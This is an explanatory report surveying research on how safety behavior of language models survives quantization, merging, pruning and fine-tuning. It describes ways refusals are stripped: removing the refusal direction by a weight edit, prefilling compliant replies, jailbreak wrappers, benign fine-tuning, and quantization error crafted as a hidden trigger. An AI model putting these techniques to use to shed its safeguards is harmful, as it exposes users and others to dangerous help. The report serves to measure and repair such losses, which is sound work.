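# How much safety behavior survives when one AI model is made from another

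## What safety behavior is, and how one model is made from another

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Companies that offer these models as assistants train them to decline dangerous requests, avoid harmful content and answer truthfully. Researchers call this the model's safety behavior. Safety behavior depends on the same numbers, called weights, that store everything else the model has learned, so changing the weights can change safety behavior too.

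Developers often make one AI model from another. They shrink a model to fit a cheaper chip, blend it with another model, teach it a new language, or use its answers to train a smaller one. In this report, the parent model is the one they start from, whose safety somebody trained or tested, and the derived model is the result. A safety test of the parent is only indirect evidence about the derived model, and the strength of that evidence depends on how the developer made the derived model.

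### From base model to assistant

Training happens in stages. In the first, called pretraining, developers show the model an enormous body of text and adjust its weights until it predicts that text well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, says this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The resulting base model has learned a great deal but does not yet behave like an assistant. The guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a base model treats an instruction as text to complete. If asked for a cake recipe, it might continue the text with a request for a pie recipe.

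Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good answers to sample instructions. Preference training often follows. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank alternative answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and training adjusts the assistant's weights to favor answers that the second model scores highly. A simpler method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, without the second model.

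Most safety training happens at this late point, as *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) notes in its survey of common practice. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) compared saved versions of several open models stage by stage. The base versions almost never refused harmful requests, and the versions after instruction training refused them reliably. The same training also made the models refuse harmless requests more often.

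Post-training may, however, only strengthen a tendency to refuse that models already have from pretraining. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work by Kissane and colleagues in which base models refused a substantial share of harmful requests. Either way, the safety stage changes the model little compared with pretraining. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as relatively small, targeted adjustments to the weights, so it is reasonable to worry about what later adjustments do to it.

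### Refusal, harmlessness and honesty as measurements

Refusal means declining a harmful request, and researchers measure it on a fixed set of prompts. The crude method is to search each reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Because this search cannot detect whether a reply is coherent or contains anything harmful, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, combined it with a second score, for which another model, Llama Guard 2, classified each reply as safe or unsafe. The second score measures harmlessness, which concerns the content of the whole reply. Honesty is a separate property, which researchers usually test with questions that have known answers and need not involve harmful requests.

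The three can change independently. A reply may open with an apology and then give the dangerous instructions. A badly damaged model may stop refusing but produce only gibberish, so it fails a refusal test without saying anything harmful. A model that refuses every harmful request in a test may still invent facts about history.

Even two measures of harmlessness can disagree. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama-3-8B base model on stock refusals and scored it on 520 harmful prompts. Llama Guard, a later version of the classifier above, marked 44.6% of its replies unsafe, compared with 92.5% for a model without safety training. That result alone would suggest that the training had halved the danger. But the score on StrongREJECT, a rubric for how much usable harmful help a reply gives, got slightly worse, rising from 0.261 to 0.290. The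 share of replies with actionable harmful detail fell only from 27.5% to 23.5%.

### Attack success and over-refusal

The usual summary figure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, give the formula:

ASR = (unsafe responses ÷ harmful prompts) × 100%

A lower attack success rate is safer. The word "attack" is slightly misleading, since even a plainly worded harmful request counts as an attack. The companion measure is over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model declines.

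Suppose a test has 200 harmful requests. The parent fulfils 4 of them, an ASR of 2%, and the derived model fulfils 12, an ASR of 6%. The ASR has risen by four percentage points, or tripled. The difference is more useful to a reader who wants to know how the model handles a typical harmful request, because the derived model still refuses 188 of the 200. The ratio matters more to an operator who receives a million such requests a year and must now expect 60,000 harmful answers instead of 20,000. A rise from 50% to 54% is also four points, but it increases failures by only 8%. A comparison should therefore give both rates, not just the difference or the ratio.

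If the test also includes 200 harmless requests, and the parent declines 10 of them and the derived model 30, over-refusal has risen from 5% to 15%. A model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero but is useless. If the ASR had also fallen in this example, part of the apparent gain in safety might have come from the derived model refusing more of everything.

Models that refuse harmful requests equally often can differ widely in how often they refuse harmless ones. In tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, the open models GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-27B both fulfilled 0.4% of harmful requests translated from English. On harmless requests with nearly the same wording, GPT-OSS-20B refused 31.8% and Qwen3.5-27B refused 3.5%. Both of these refusal rates are probably too high, because human raters agreed that a request was harmless in only 65% of the cases they checked. Mislabeled requests are a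 much weaker explanation for the gap between the two models, since both received the same prompts.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *RAS* that an ASR depends on the prompts, the settings for generating text and whoever or whatever labels the replies, as well as on the model. Liu and colleagues scored one unmodified model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on one set of prompts with three labeling methods and got ASRs of 10.7%, 8.3% and 13.3%. The five-point spread is larger than the rise in the example above. The ASRs of a parent and a derived model are comparable only if everything else about the test stays the same.

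### Five ways to make a derived model

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 reduces the number of possible codes for a weight from 65,536 to 16, and shrinks a model of eight billion weights from about 16 gigabytes to about 4. The rounding slightly changes nearly all the quantized weights. The common methods use no safety data, though some use a small sample of ordinary text to choose the rounding.

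Merging combines the weights of several models, normally descendants of one base model, without further training. The simplest version is an average. A common alternative uses task vectors, where a task vector is the weights of a fine-tuned model minus the weights of the model it started from:

τ = θ(tuned) − θ(start)

The developer multiplies two or more of these differences by chosen factors and adds the results to the starting model. Weights change wherever the models being combined differ, and safety data affects the result only through the training those models had already received.

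Continued pretraining resumes next-word training on raw text, usually to teach the model a language or a field such as medicine. It can change every weight. The text rarely contains refusals or conversations of any kind, so the training includes safety data only if the developer mixes some in or repeats part of the post-training afterwards.

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, or on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each token. Only the student's weights change. The student may be smaller than the teacher and may come from a different base model. The prompts determine whether the training data includes safety data. If they contain no harmful requests, the training data won't include the teacher's refusals of such requests.

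In a base-model swap, the developer redoes the post-training on a new base model. All the weights differ from the parent's, but the post-training data and recipe carry over, so this change, unlike the others, normally includes all the safety data.

### Three senses of "survives"

A claim that safety survived one of these changes can mean that the derived model responds to ordinary harmful requests as its parent did, that it resists adversarial prompts (those written to get around refusals) as well as its parent did, or that its safety behavior lasts through further training. Safety can survive in the first sense but not in the other two.

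Neuwinger and colleagues found that Apertus-v1.5-8B, an open Swiss model, fulfilled 1.8% of plainly worded harmful requests adapted to local cultures, but 24.6% when they wrapped such requests in jailbreak text, such as an elaborate fictional framing. Repeated attempts also make a harmful answer more likely. With one wrapper per request, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave a harmful answer to 20% of requests; with ten different wrappers, it did so at least once for 60%. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 1% and 4%. A fair test of how well safety behavior survives jailbreaks therefore has to give the parent and the derived model the same number of attempts.

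A model that seems very safe can lose its safety behavior when it is trained further. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a Mistral model gave harmful answers to 0.06% of harmful requests after safety training and to 75.4% after further training on ordinary, harmless instructions. This matters because anyone who downloads an open model can make a new one from it, and that model can be modified in turn.

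### Refusal and the first few tokens

Two findings from June 2024 help explain why small changes can have large effects. The first concerns the opening words of a reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The corresponding base model, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers made its replies begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", that share dropped to 2.1%, because pretraining alone had taught the model how such a sentence continues.

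Safety training can therefore take a shortcut and change little beyond the opening. To see whether it does, Qi and colleagues compared the assistant and base versions along the text of harmful answers. At each position k they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ:

D(k) = KL( π_aligned(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<k) )

Here x is the request, y_<k is the answer up to that position, and each π gives a model's probabilities for the next token. The divergence was large at the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. When the researchers supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the assistants' ASR rose from near zero to over 50% as that beginning got longer. They argue that this happens because human-written training examples almost never contain an answer that starts to comply and then stops, and because a model that always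 opens with a refusal gets hardly any penalty for what it would have written otherwise. Qi and colleagues presented the work at the ICLR conference in 2025.

Zhang and colleagues add a reason why such openings are easy to lose. They trained a model on a fixed refusal and, separately, on a fixed sentence unrelated to the request. The model learned both almost perfectly within about 100 training steps, including on harmful prompts it had not seen. Training on replies that discussed the particular request made far smaller corrections to the weights. A model seems to learn a stock refusal much as it would memorize any other string.

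Newer models still have this weakness. Li and colleagues tested 32 open models released up to December 2025, placing the same encouraging text either at the end of the user's request or at the start of the model's reply. The text raised ASR by about 3 to 5 points in the request and by about 35 to 41 points in the reply. One model, Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, went from 0.6% to 96.5%. However, training can extend the effect further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a staged form of DPO that suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard form between tokens 20 and 100 of a reply. Shallow safety behavior is therefore common, but how shallow it is may vary between parent models.

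### The refusal direction

The other 2024 finding concerns activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. Arditi and colleagues ran 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion weights, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded activations just after the instruction, at the tokens of the chat template, which mark who is speaking in a conversation. At each layer and token position, they subtracted the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones. Each difference was a candidate direction, and they kept the one that controlled refusal best.

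Adding this refusal direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests; one declined to list the benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous. Removing it had the opposite effect. If r̂ is the direction scaled to length one and x is an activation, the removal is

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

which subtracts whatever part of x points along r̂ and leaves the rest. A one-time edit to the weights does the same job permanently, without any training. On a standard set of harmful requests the edit raised the ASR of Qwen 7B from 7.0% to 79.2%. For Llama-2 7B it rose from zero to only 22.6% with the model's default system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), but reached 79.9% without that prompt. Since the edit did little damage to other abilities, a derived model can evidently keep its parent's skills and lose its refusals.

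Later work has complicated the idea of a single refusal direction. In February 2026, Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of requests with missing information, and of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. The cosine similarity between two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles, was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, and mostly the wording of the refusals differed. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the direction for any one kind of refusal turned at most 14.1% of refusals into answers, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds turned 81.1%. The models had only seven to nine billion weights, so the pattern may not hold in much larger ones.

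Recognizing harm also appears to be separate from refusing. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes 2025 experiments by Zhao and colleagues in which a jailbreak suppressed the refusal while the model's activations still marked the request as harmful. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites other 2026 work that splits refusal into recognition and execution. A derived model that has stopped refusing may therefore have lost either the ability to recognize harm or the ability to act on it by refusing, and the attack success rate alone is not enough to tell which.

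The refusal direction is still informative for related models. Huang and colleagues took refusal directions from the official releases of three model families and measured how closely 18 other models from those families still matched them. This score had a correlation of 0.93 with the share of harmful requests that the models did not fulfil. Some models did not fit this pattern, including a role-play variant of Llama that fulfilled far more harmful requests than its score suggested.

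In models that write out their reasoning before they answer, refusal depends on that reasoning as well as on the activations. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that steering these models' activations worked less well when their written reasoning stayed fixed. Reasoning text that already leaned toward compliance also influenced the answer after the steering had stopped. Training that changes how a model reasons could therefore change what it refuses.

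## Whether a quantized copy still refuses

Chat models that run on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies of the models their developers tested. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, notes that a third party often makes the copy with a single command, and that people usually check only whether it is still capable. Some 4-bit copies refuse about as often as the originals, others have lost most of their refusals, and a few refuse more.

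### Rounding weights to 4 bits

The simplest method, round-to-nearest, divides the weights into groups, often of 64, and spaces the 16 available values evenly between the smallest and largest weight in each group. The gap between neighboring values is the group's scale:

s = (w_max − w_min) ÷ 15

The file then holds a code q between 0 and 15 for each weight w, and the computer works out an approximate weight ŵ when the model runs:

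q = round((w − w_min) ÷ s)

ŵ = w_min + q × s

If the smallest weight in a group is −0.30 and the largest is 0.45, the scale is 0.05. Five of the weights might be quantized as follows.

| Original weight | Code | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
| −0.12 | 4 | −0.10 | +0.02 |
| 0.07 | 7 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| 0.21 | 10 | 0.20 | −0.01 |
| 0.45 | 15 | 0.45 | 0 |

No error in this group can exceed half the scale, or 0.025. A single large weight raises that limit for every weight in the group. If the largest weight were 1.20, the scale would be 0.10 and the errors could be twice as big. Smaller groups limit this problem but take more space, because every group needs its own scale and smallest value. If each of those two numbers takes 16 bits, groups of 64 use 4.5 bits per weight and groups of 32 use 5. In two small models that Kaya quantized with groups of 64,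 the error in a typical weight matrix was about 9% as large as the matrix itself.

Most published copies use more elaborate methods. GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. Its common variants, such as Q4_K_M, spend extra bits on some matrices, and the digit in the name gives the approximate number of bits per weight. These variants don't require sample text, but AWQ and GPTQ both run a small amount of ordinary text through the model to decide how to round. AWQ finds the inputs that matter most to each matrix and rescales the corresponding weights so they lose less precision. GPTQ rounds a matrix one column at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to compensate for the errors so far. Two 4-bit files of the same size can therefore contain very different errors. In Kaya's builds (quantized versions of a model), the errors from GPTQ had a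 cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from round-to-nearest.

### Quality scores and lost refusals

Developers often check first whether a quantized model still writes well, and test its safety later or not at all. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined whether this shortcut is sound by measuring quality and safety on the same versions of each model. The June 2026 audit covered six open models with about one to seven billion weights. Kadadekar tested them in up to seven GGUF formats and in 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ versions, for a total of 51 combinations of model and format, or rows. Each row was nominally allotted 735 quality prompts and 468 safety prompts. One of the quality scores, BERTScore, measures how close a reply is in meaning to a reference answer.

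Kadadekar labels a row "hidden-danger" if it satisfies two conditions:

change in quality ≥ −2 percentage points

change in refusal ≤ −10 percentage points

Someone who looked only at quality would approve such a build. Nine rows met the definition, including seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
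| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |

The AWQ and GPTQ builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B lost quality as well as safety, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them. The 4-bit and 5-bit GGUF builds (Q4_K_M and Q5_K_M) did much better. None changed its refusal rate by more than 2.73 points, based on an AI model's labels of the replies. Kadadekar still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M builds after the full set of safety checks, and treats Q5_K_M as a cautious minimum that still needs testing.

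The rise of more than eight points in BERTScore for Llama-3.2-1B probably reflects a weakness of the score, since rounding destroys information and is unlikely to have made the model that much better. The shortcut is still unreliable, because developers use scores of this kind. Kadadekar also compared every quality measure with every safety measure across the formats of each model. All 36 pairings had a positive correlation in some models and a negative one in others. For BERTScore and refusal, the correlation was positive in three models and negative in three. Each correlation rests on only a handful of formats, but there is no sign of a quality threshold that would work for every model.

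The labels are a more serious worry, and no human checked them. A second AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabeled 11,470 items and agreed with the first on 89.9% of them, and Kadadekar reports that all ten hidden-danger and near-hidden-danger rows kept their status. But by the first judge's labels, the largest change in refusal was 56.82 points for AWQ, 51.36 for GPTQ and only 8.18 for Q3_K_S. The exact sizes of the changes in the table, and the rows near the ten-point line, are therefore less certain than the collapse in refusal at the top.

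### Two models that changed in opposite directions

Kaya's November 2026 study covers only three models but measures the changes more carefully. Kaya registered the main tests before collecting the data, though in a private repository rather than a public registry. The main 4-bit builds used round-to-nearest with groups of 64, and Kaya compared each one with its parent on the same prompts.

The comparison separates shift from churn. Shift is the change in a rate, such as the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils. Churn is the share of prompts whose label changes in either direction. If, out of 100 requests, a copy answers ten that its parent refused and refuses ten that its parent answered, the shift is zero and churn is 20%.

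Kaya first measured both quantities in 8-bit builds, which predict text almost exactly as their parents do. Depending on the model, 3.0% to 10.1% of labels changed, but no rate moved by more than 1.2 points. Running the same weights twice gave identical text, so the label changes did not come from randomness in the computation. A tiny change to the weights can alter one early word, and the rest of the reply then follows from it. So a few prompts on which only the copy misbehaves are poor evidence that quantization made the model less safe.

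Two of the models behaved differently at 4 bits. On 400 jailbreak prompts that Kaya had held back for the final test, Llama-3.2-3B fulfilled 45.0% of requests at full precision and 34.8% as a 4-bit copy, a drop of 10.3 points before rounding (95% confidence interval 6.2 to 14.0). The 8-bit copy showed no significant change.

Qwen2.5-3B changed in the opposite direction in a different test, where Kaya supplied the beginning of a compliant reply. According to the AI judge, the parent continued into harmful content for 18.0% of requests and the 4-bit copy for 24.2%. The increase was 19.4 percentage points by human labels, with an interval from 6.0 to 33.4. Most of the disagreement concerned replies that reached the 128-token limit just as they began to comply, which Kaya, the only human labeler, counted as harmful and the AI judge often didn't. It is therefore clearer that harmful replies increased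 than by how much.

The two models each shifted significantly in a different test, so either test alone would have missed one of the shifts. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant shift in either test.

The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B also refused harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak more often than its parent did (15.2% compared with 9.5%), but it refused plainly worded harmless requests about as often. This suggests that the copy became more sensitive to jailbreak-style wording rather than better at recognizing harm. Kaya didn't register this comparison in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

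### Real and imitation rounding errors

Such shifts have two possible explanations. Refusal might be so fragile that any disturbance of a certain size pushes a given model in the same direction, or the direction might depend on exactly which weights move up and which move down. Kaya made imitation rounding errors to tell these explanations apart.

The copy's weights are W + E, where W is the parent's weights and E is the error that 4-bit rounding adds. Kaya shuffled the errors within each group of 64, which kept their sizes but moved them to different weights. Other builds replaced E with Gaussian noise of equal size, reversed the sign of E to give W − E, halved E, or doubled it. The table gives the shifts in percentage points, where a positive number means more harmful or compliant replies.

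| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, compliant opening supplied | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit error | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Shuffled (three builds) | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian (three builds) | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Sign reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The six random builds shifted by an average of +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B, both indistinguishable from zero. The real rounding error had a much larger effect, which grew with the size of the error and changed direction when the error's sign was reversed. Each sign-reversed build differed clearly from the real 4-bit build but not significantly from the parent. Kaya concludes that the direction of each shift depends on the specific rounding error.

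A rough approximation helps to explain the pattern. Suppose g_i is the amount by which a small increase in weight i would raise the rate of harmful replies. If the whole error is multiplied by a, the shift is about

shift(a) ≈ a × Σ g_i E_i

Some errors push the refusal rate up and others push it down, so most of the terms cancel and the remainder determines the shift. Reversing every error reverses the sum, and doubling every error doubles it. Shuffling the errors changes which weight each one is matched with, so the remainder can be positive or negative.

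This result doesn't mean that quantization inherently weakens or strengthens refusal. Individual random builds moved Llama-3.2-3B by as much as 7.3 points, and its three shuffled builds averaged about half the real shift. Six random builds per model are too few to establish how unusual the real errors were. A cautious reading is that each build has its own error, which affects refusal differently, and that nobody can yet predict that effect from the file's size. Researchers have even exploited quantization error by choosing weights that make a model behave well at full precision but harmfully once quantized.

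Results from other formats support the cautious reading. AWQ reproduced the shift in Qwen2.5-3B (+4.8 points) but not the one in Llama-3.2-3B (+1.0). Q4_K_M produced no significant shift in either. A 4-bit format called MXFP4 damaged text prediction more than any other sound build, yet it left Qwen2.5-3B's rate almost unchanged and cut Llama-3.2-3B's by 16.0 points. Standard checks of text prediction can also miss a shift. With half the real quantization error, Llama-3.2-3B predicted text almost as well as before, but its rate of complying with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 points.

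### Why audits disagree

Kadadekar and Kaya both tested Llama-3.2-3B and found little change in the Q4_K_M build, but their AWQ and GPTQ results differed. In Kadadekar's audit, refusal rates fell by more than 20 points in both builds. In Kaya's, the AWQ build hardly changed, and the GPTQ build's compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 5.2 points. The two used different conversion software and different prompts, so "Llama-3.2-3B in GPTQ" can refer to different models with different levels of safety.

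The best method can also depend on the model. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) compared AWQ with QUIK, which leaves the most influential weights unrounded. On 1,067 difficult questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave safe replies 93.1% of the time at full precision, 93.3% with 4-bit QUIK and 89.5% with 4-bit AWQ. Mistral-7B did better with AWQ, giving safe replies 83.1% of the time, compared with 76.4% with QUIK and 84.8% at full precision. The audit covers 66 quantized variants by Kaya's count, and it found no method that was consistently safest. It is also one of the few audits with substantial human labeling. Five linguists rated replies from the Llama model, and the AI judge agreed with them 92% of the time.

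The measured loss also depends on the prompts. AWQ lowered Llama-3.1-8B's safety score by only 0.6 points on an older, easier set of questions, compared with 3.6 on the difficult set. An audit that uses only easy questions may miss the problem because the copy still handles the clearest cases.

Some audits change more than the rounding. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report an ASR of 0.3% for Llama-2-7B-Chat at full precision and 42.4% after 4-bit AWQ. However, they measured the second figure with sampling settings known to weaken refusals. The full-precision model fulfilled 25.1% of the requests with those settings, so AWQ accounts for only about 17 points of the 42-point rise. They also tested methods that train the model as part of quantization. One of these, QLoRA, raised the ASR to 42.3% at 4 bits and 41.7% at 8 bits, even with harmless training examples. Because 8-bit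 rounding is much finer, the training may have caused most of the increase. Training doesn't fully explain the results, though, because 8-bit AWQ involves none and also raised the ASR in their tests, contrary to what Kaya found with other 8-bit builds.

*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) studied quantization together with temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Kaya cites it as evidence that some audits find that models quantized to 4 bits change little or refuse more. Kaya also summarizes a 2026 study of 16 models by Wu and colleagues, which found that quantization shrinks the gap between a model's preferred option and the alternative, called the decision margin, and shrinks it more for some kinds of decision than for others. If refusal works this way, a parent that refuses many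 requests by a small margin is at greater risk of losing refusals than one that refuses them by a large margin, even when both have the same refusal rate.

Studies also commonly find little change after quantization. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 1.7 to 9 billion weights at 16, 8 and 4 bits. On 313 harmful prompts, the share of harmful answers changed by at most about three percentage points. The 4-bit copy of Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 5.4% of the prompts, compared with 6.7% for its parent. These results don't contradict the large losses Kadadekar found, because the two audits used different models and 4-bit formats.

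### An intact refusal direction

Kadadekar compared the AWQ and GPTQ builds with their full-precision parents on the refusal direction, the direction in a model's activations that separates refused from answered requests. The cosine similarity was above 0.97, even in builds whose refusals had collapsed, so rounding had evidently neither erased the direction nor turned it much.

A quantized copy's refusal direction can match its parent's almost perfectly while the copy still complies with harmful requests. This limits the usefulness of comparing refusal directions between related models, as Huang and colleagues did. A developer who checked only the refusal direction could approve a copy that had lost most of its refusals.

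The loss might instead come from a change in how far a harmful request moves the activations along the direction. Kaya measured this distance and found that the real rounding errors moved Qwen2.5-3B toward compliance and Llama-3.2-3B toward refusal, as expected. But other builds of Qwen2.5-3B moved nearly as far toward compliance without giving more harmful answers. Across 15 builds, the distance had no statistically significant correlation with behavior. The correlation was stronger in Llama-3.2-3B, but the build with twice the normal error, whose behavior changed the most, moved the wrong way along the direction.

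A quantized copy may also still recognize harm. Prosvirnin and colleagues looked for danger-related words in the models' internal activations just before the reply began. They calculated how often a randomly chosen harmful prompt produced a stronger signal than a harmless prompt with alarming wording. For Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, this happened about 97% of the time, and 4-bit rounding lowered that by less than one percentage point. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, it fell from 89.5% to about 85%. Since these models' behavior hardly changed either, the experiment can't show whether recognition survives in a copy that refuses far less often.

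Kadadekar found that neurons responding differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons. The difference was about the same in copies that still refused, so it can't be used to identify the copies that stopped refusing.

### Pruning

Pruning compresses a model by setting some of its weights to zero. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared it with quantization on a safety score that combines resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of misuse and avoidance of over-refusal. The score is scaled so that the parent model scores 100.

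After Wanda, a common pruning method, removed half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, the model's safety score was 100.7, but its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 76.8% to 19.5%. Qwen-2.5-7B lost less accuracy after the same pruning, falling from 86.7% to 75.8%, but its safety score dropped to 76.7. The two models' safety scores were closer together after quantization. Llama scored 98.0 and Qwen 93.1 with 4-bit AWQ, and they scored 84.4 and 86.8 with GPTQ.

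Retained performance and retained safety were practically uncorrelated (−0.04) across 17 combinations of model and compression method. That agrees with Kadadekar's finding on a wider range of tasks and extends it beyond quantization. But changes that offset each other may not show up in a combined score, so a score near 100 doesn't prove that a pruned model refuses the same requests as before.

### Larger models and other languages

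Nearly all the models above have fewer than ten billion weights, and Kadadekar warns against applying the results to models with 13 billion or more. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights, but they quantized the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for text the model has already processed, instead of the weights. They found no number of bits that was safe for every model. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3%. A similar gap between quality and safety therefore appears even when the weights are left intact. Researchers have done little testing of how often ordinary 4-bit weights cause this gap in the largest models.

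English prompts also dominate these audits. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) includes safety tests in English, Korean and Arabic, and reports that quantization did more damage outside English. A copy that passes a test in English may therefore need testing in every other language its users speak. The paper also proposes finding the weights most important for safety and fairness and protecting them during quantization, which requires no retraining.

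### Repairing a quantized model

Chen and colleagues' method, Q-resafe, retrains part of the quantized copy. They give the copy and its parent the same prompts, mark the parent's reply as the better one in each pair, and train the copy on these pairs with DPO, so nobody has to write or rank answers. If the parent is unavailable, another model with good safety training can supply the preferred replies.

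To limit side effects, the method changes only the weights that seem most important for safety. It scores each weight w by

I = |w × ∂L/∂w|

where L measures how improbable the model finds a given reply. The score estimates how much L would change if the weight were zero. In the standard setting, training may alter the top 60% of weights, and the method recalculates the scores every 1,000 steps. The repaired weights are

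Q = Q₀ + round(M ⊙ AB)

Here Q₀ is the quantized weights and AB is a learned correction, stored as the product of two smaller matrices. The mask M is 1 for weights that may change and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Rounding the correction keeps the repaired model in its low-precision format.

For a 4-bit copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat made with QLoRA, the repair lowered the ASR from 42.3% to 2.4%, not far above the parent's 0.3%. It took 1.2 hours of GPU time. Ordinary DPO reached the same 2.4% in 3.8 hours, so selecting weights mainly saved time. The selection also has to include a large share of the weights. In a related test, changing the top 60% of weights gave an ASR of 1.8%, but changing only the top 20% left it at 13.9%. This is evidence against the idea that a small fraction of the weights controls safety. At 2 bits, the repaired model still had an ASR of 12.4%.

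Chen and colleagues also tried a version of their method for AWQ that needs no training. It keeps the safety-critical weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4. With the sampling settings that had produced the 42.4% figure, the ASR was 25.0%, almost the same as the full-precision model's 25.1%. This preserved the parent's refusals but didn't correct its existing weakness to those settings.

The experiments cover only Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct, both much older than the models in the 2026 audits. Chen and colleagues checked usefulness with two general benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, which don't measure over-refusal. Some of the recovered safety could therefore be over-refusal, as with Kaya's Llama-3.2-3B, which refused harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks.

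## Merging a model trained to refuse with one trained to grade harm

Quantization disturbs a model's weights with rounding errors. Merging changes them by amounts that another model learned in training, so one trained behavior can displace another. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues showed that this can happen between two safety behaviors when they merged a model trained to refuse jailbreaks with one trained to grade the harmfulness of medical requests (*Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, July 2026). The merged models still refused jailbreaks but could hardly grade harm.

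### Four ways to merge

Averaging two models that developers trained separately from scratch usually ruins both, because the same position in each network does an unrelated job. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that models fine-tuned from one starting model avoid this problem, since their internal units keep the same roles and their weights stay close together. They also give a limit on how much worse the average can be:

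loss(average) − ½(loss₁ + loss₂) ≤ (K ÷ 8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of two fully trained models, and K is a limit on how sharply the loss can curve. The guarantee weakens with the square of the distance between θ₁ and θ₂.

Linear averaging adds half of each task vector to the starting weights:

θ(merged) = θ(start) + ½τ₁ + ½τ₂

Developers can also add a task vector to a different base model, which a later section covers.

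SLERP, short for spherical linear interpolation, follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. If Ω is the angle between them, the midpoint is

θ(merged) = [sin(Ω ÷ 2) ÷ sin Ω] × (θ₁ + θ₂)

When the angle is small, the fraction is almost exactly one half, and SLERP gives the same result as averaging.

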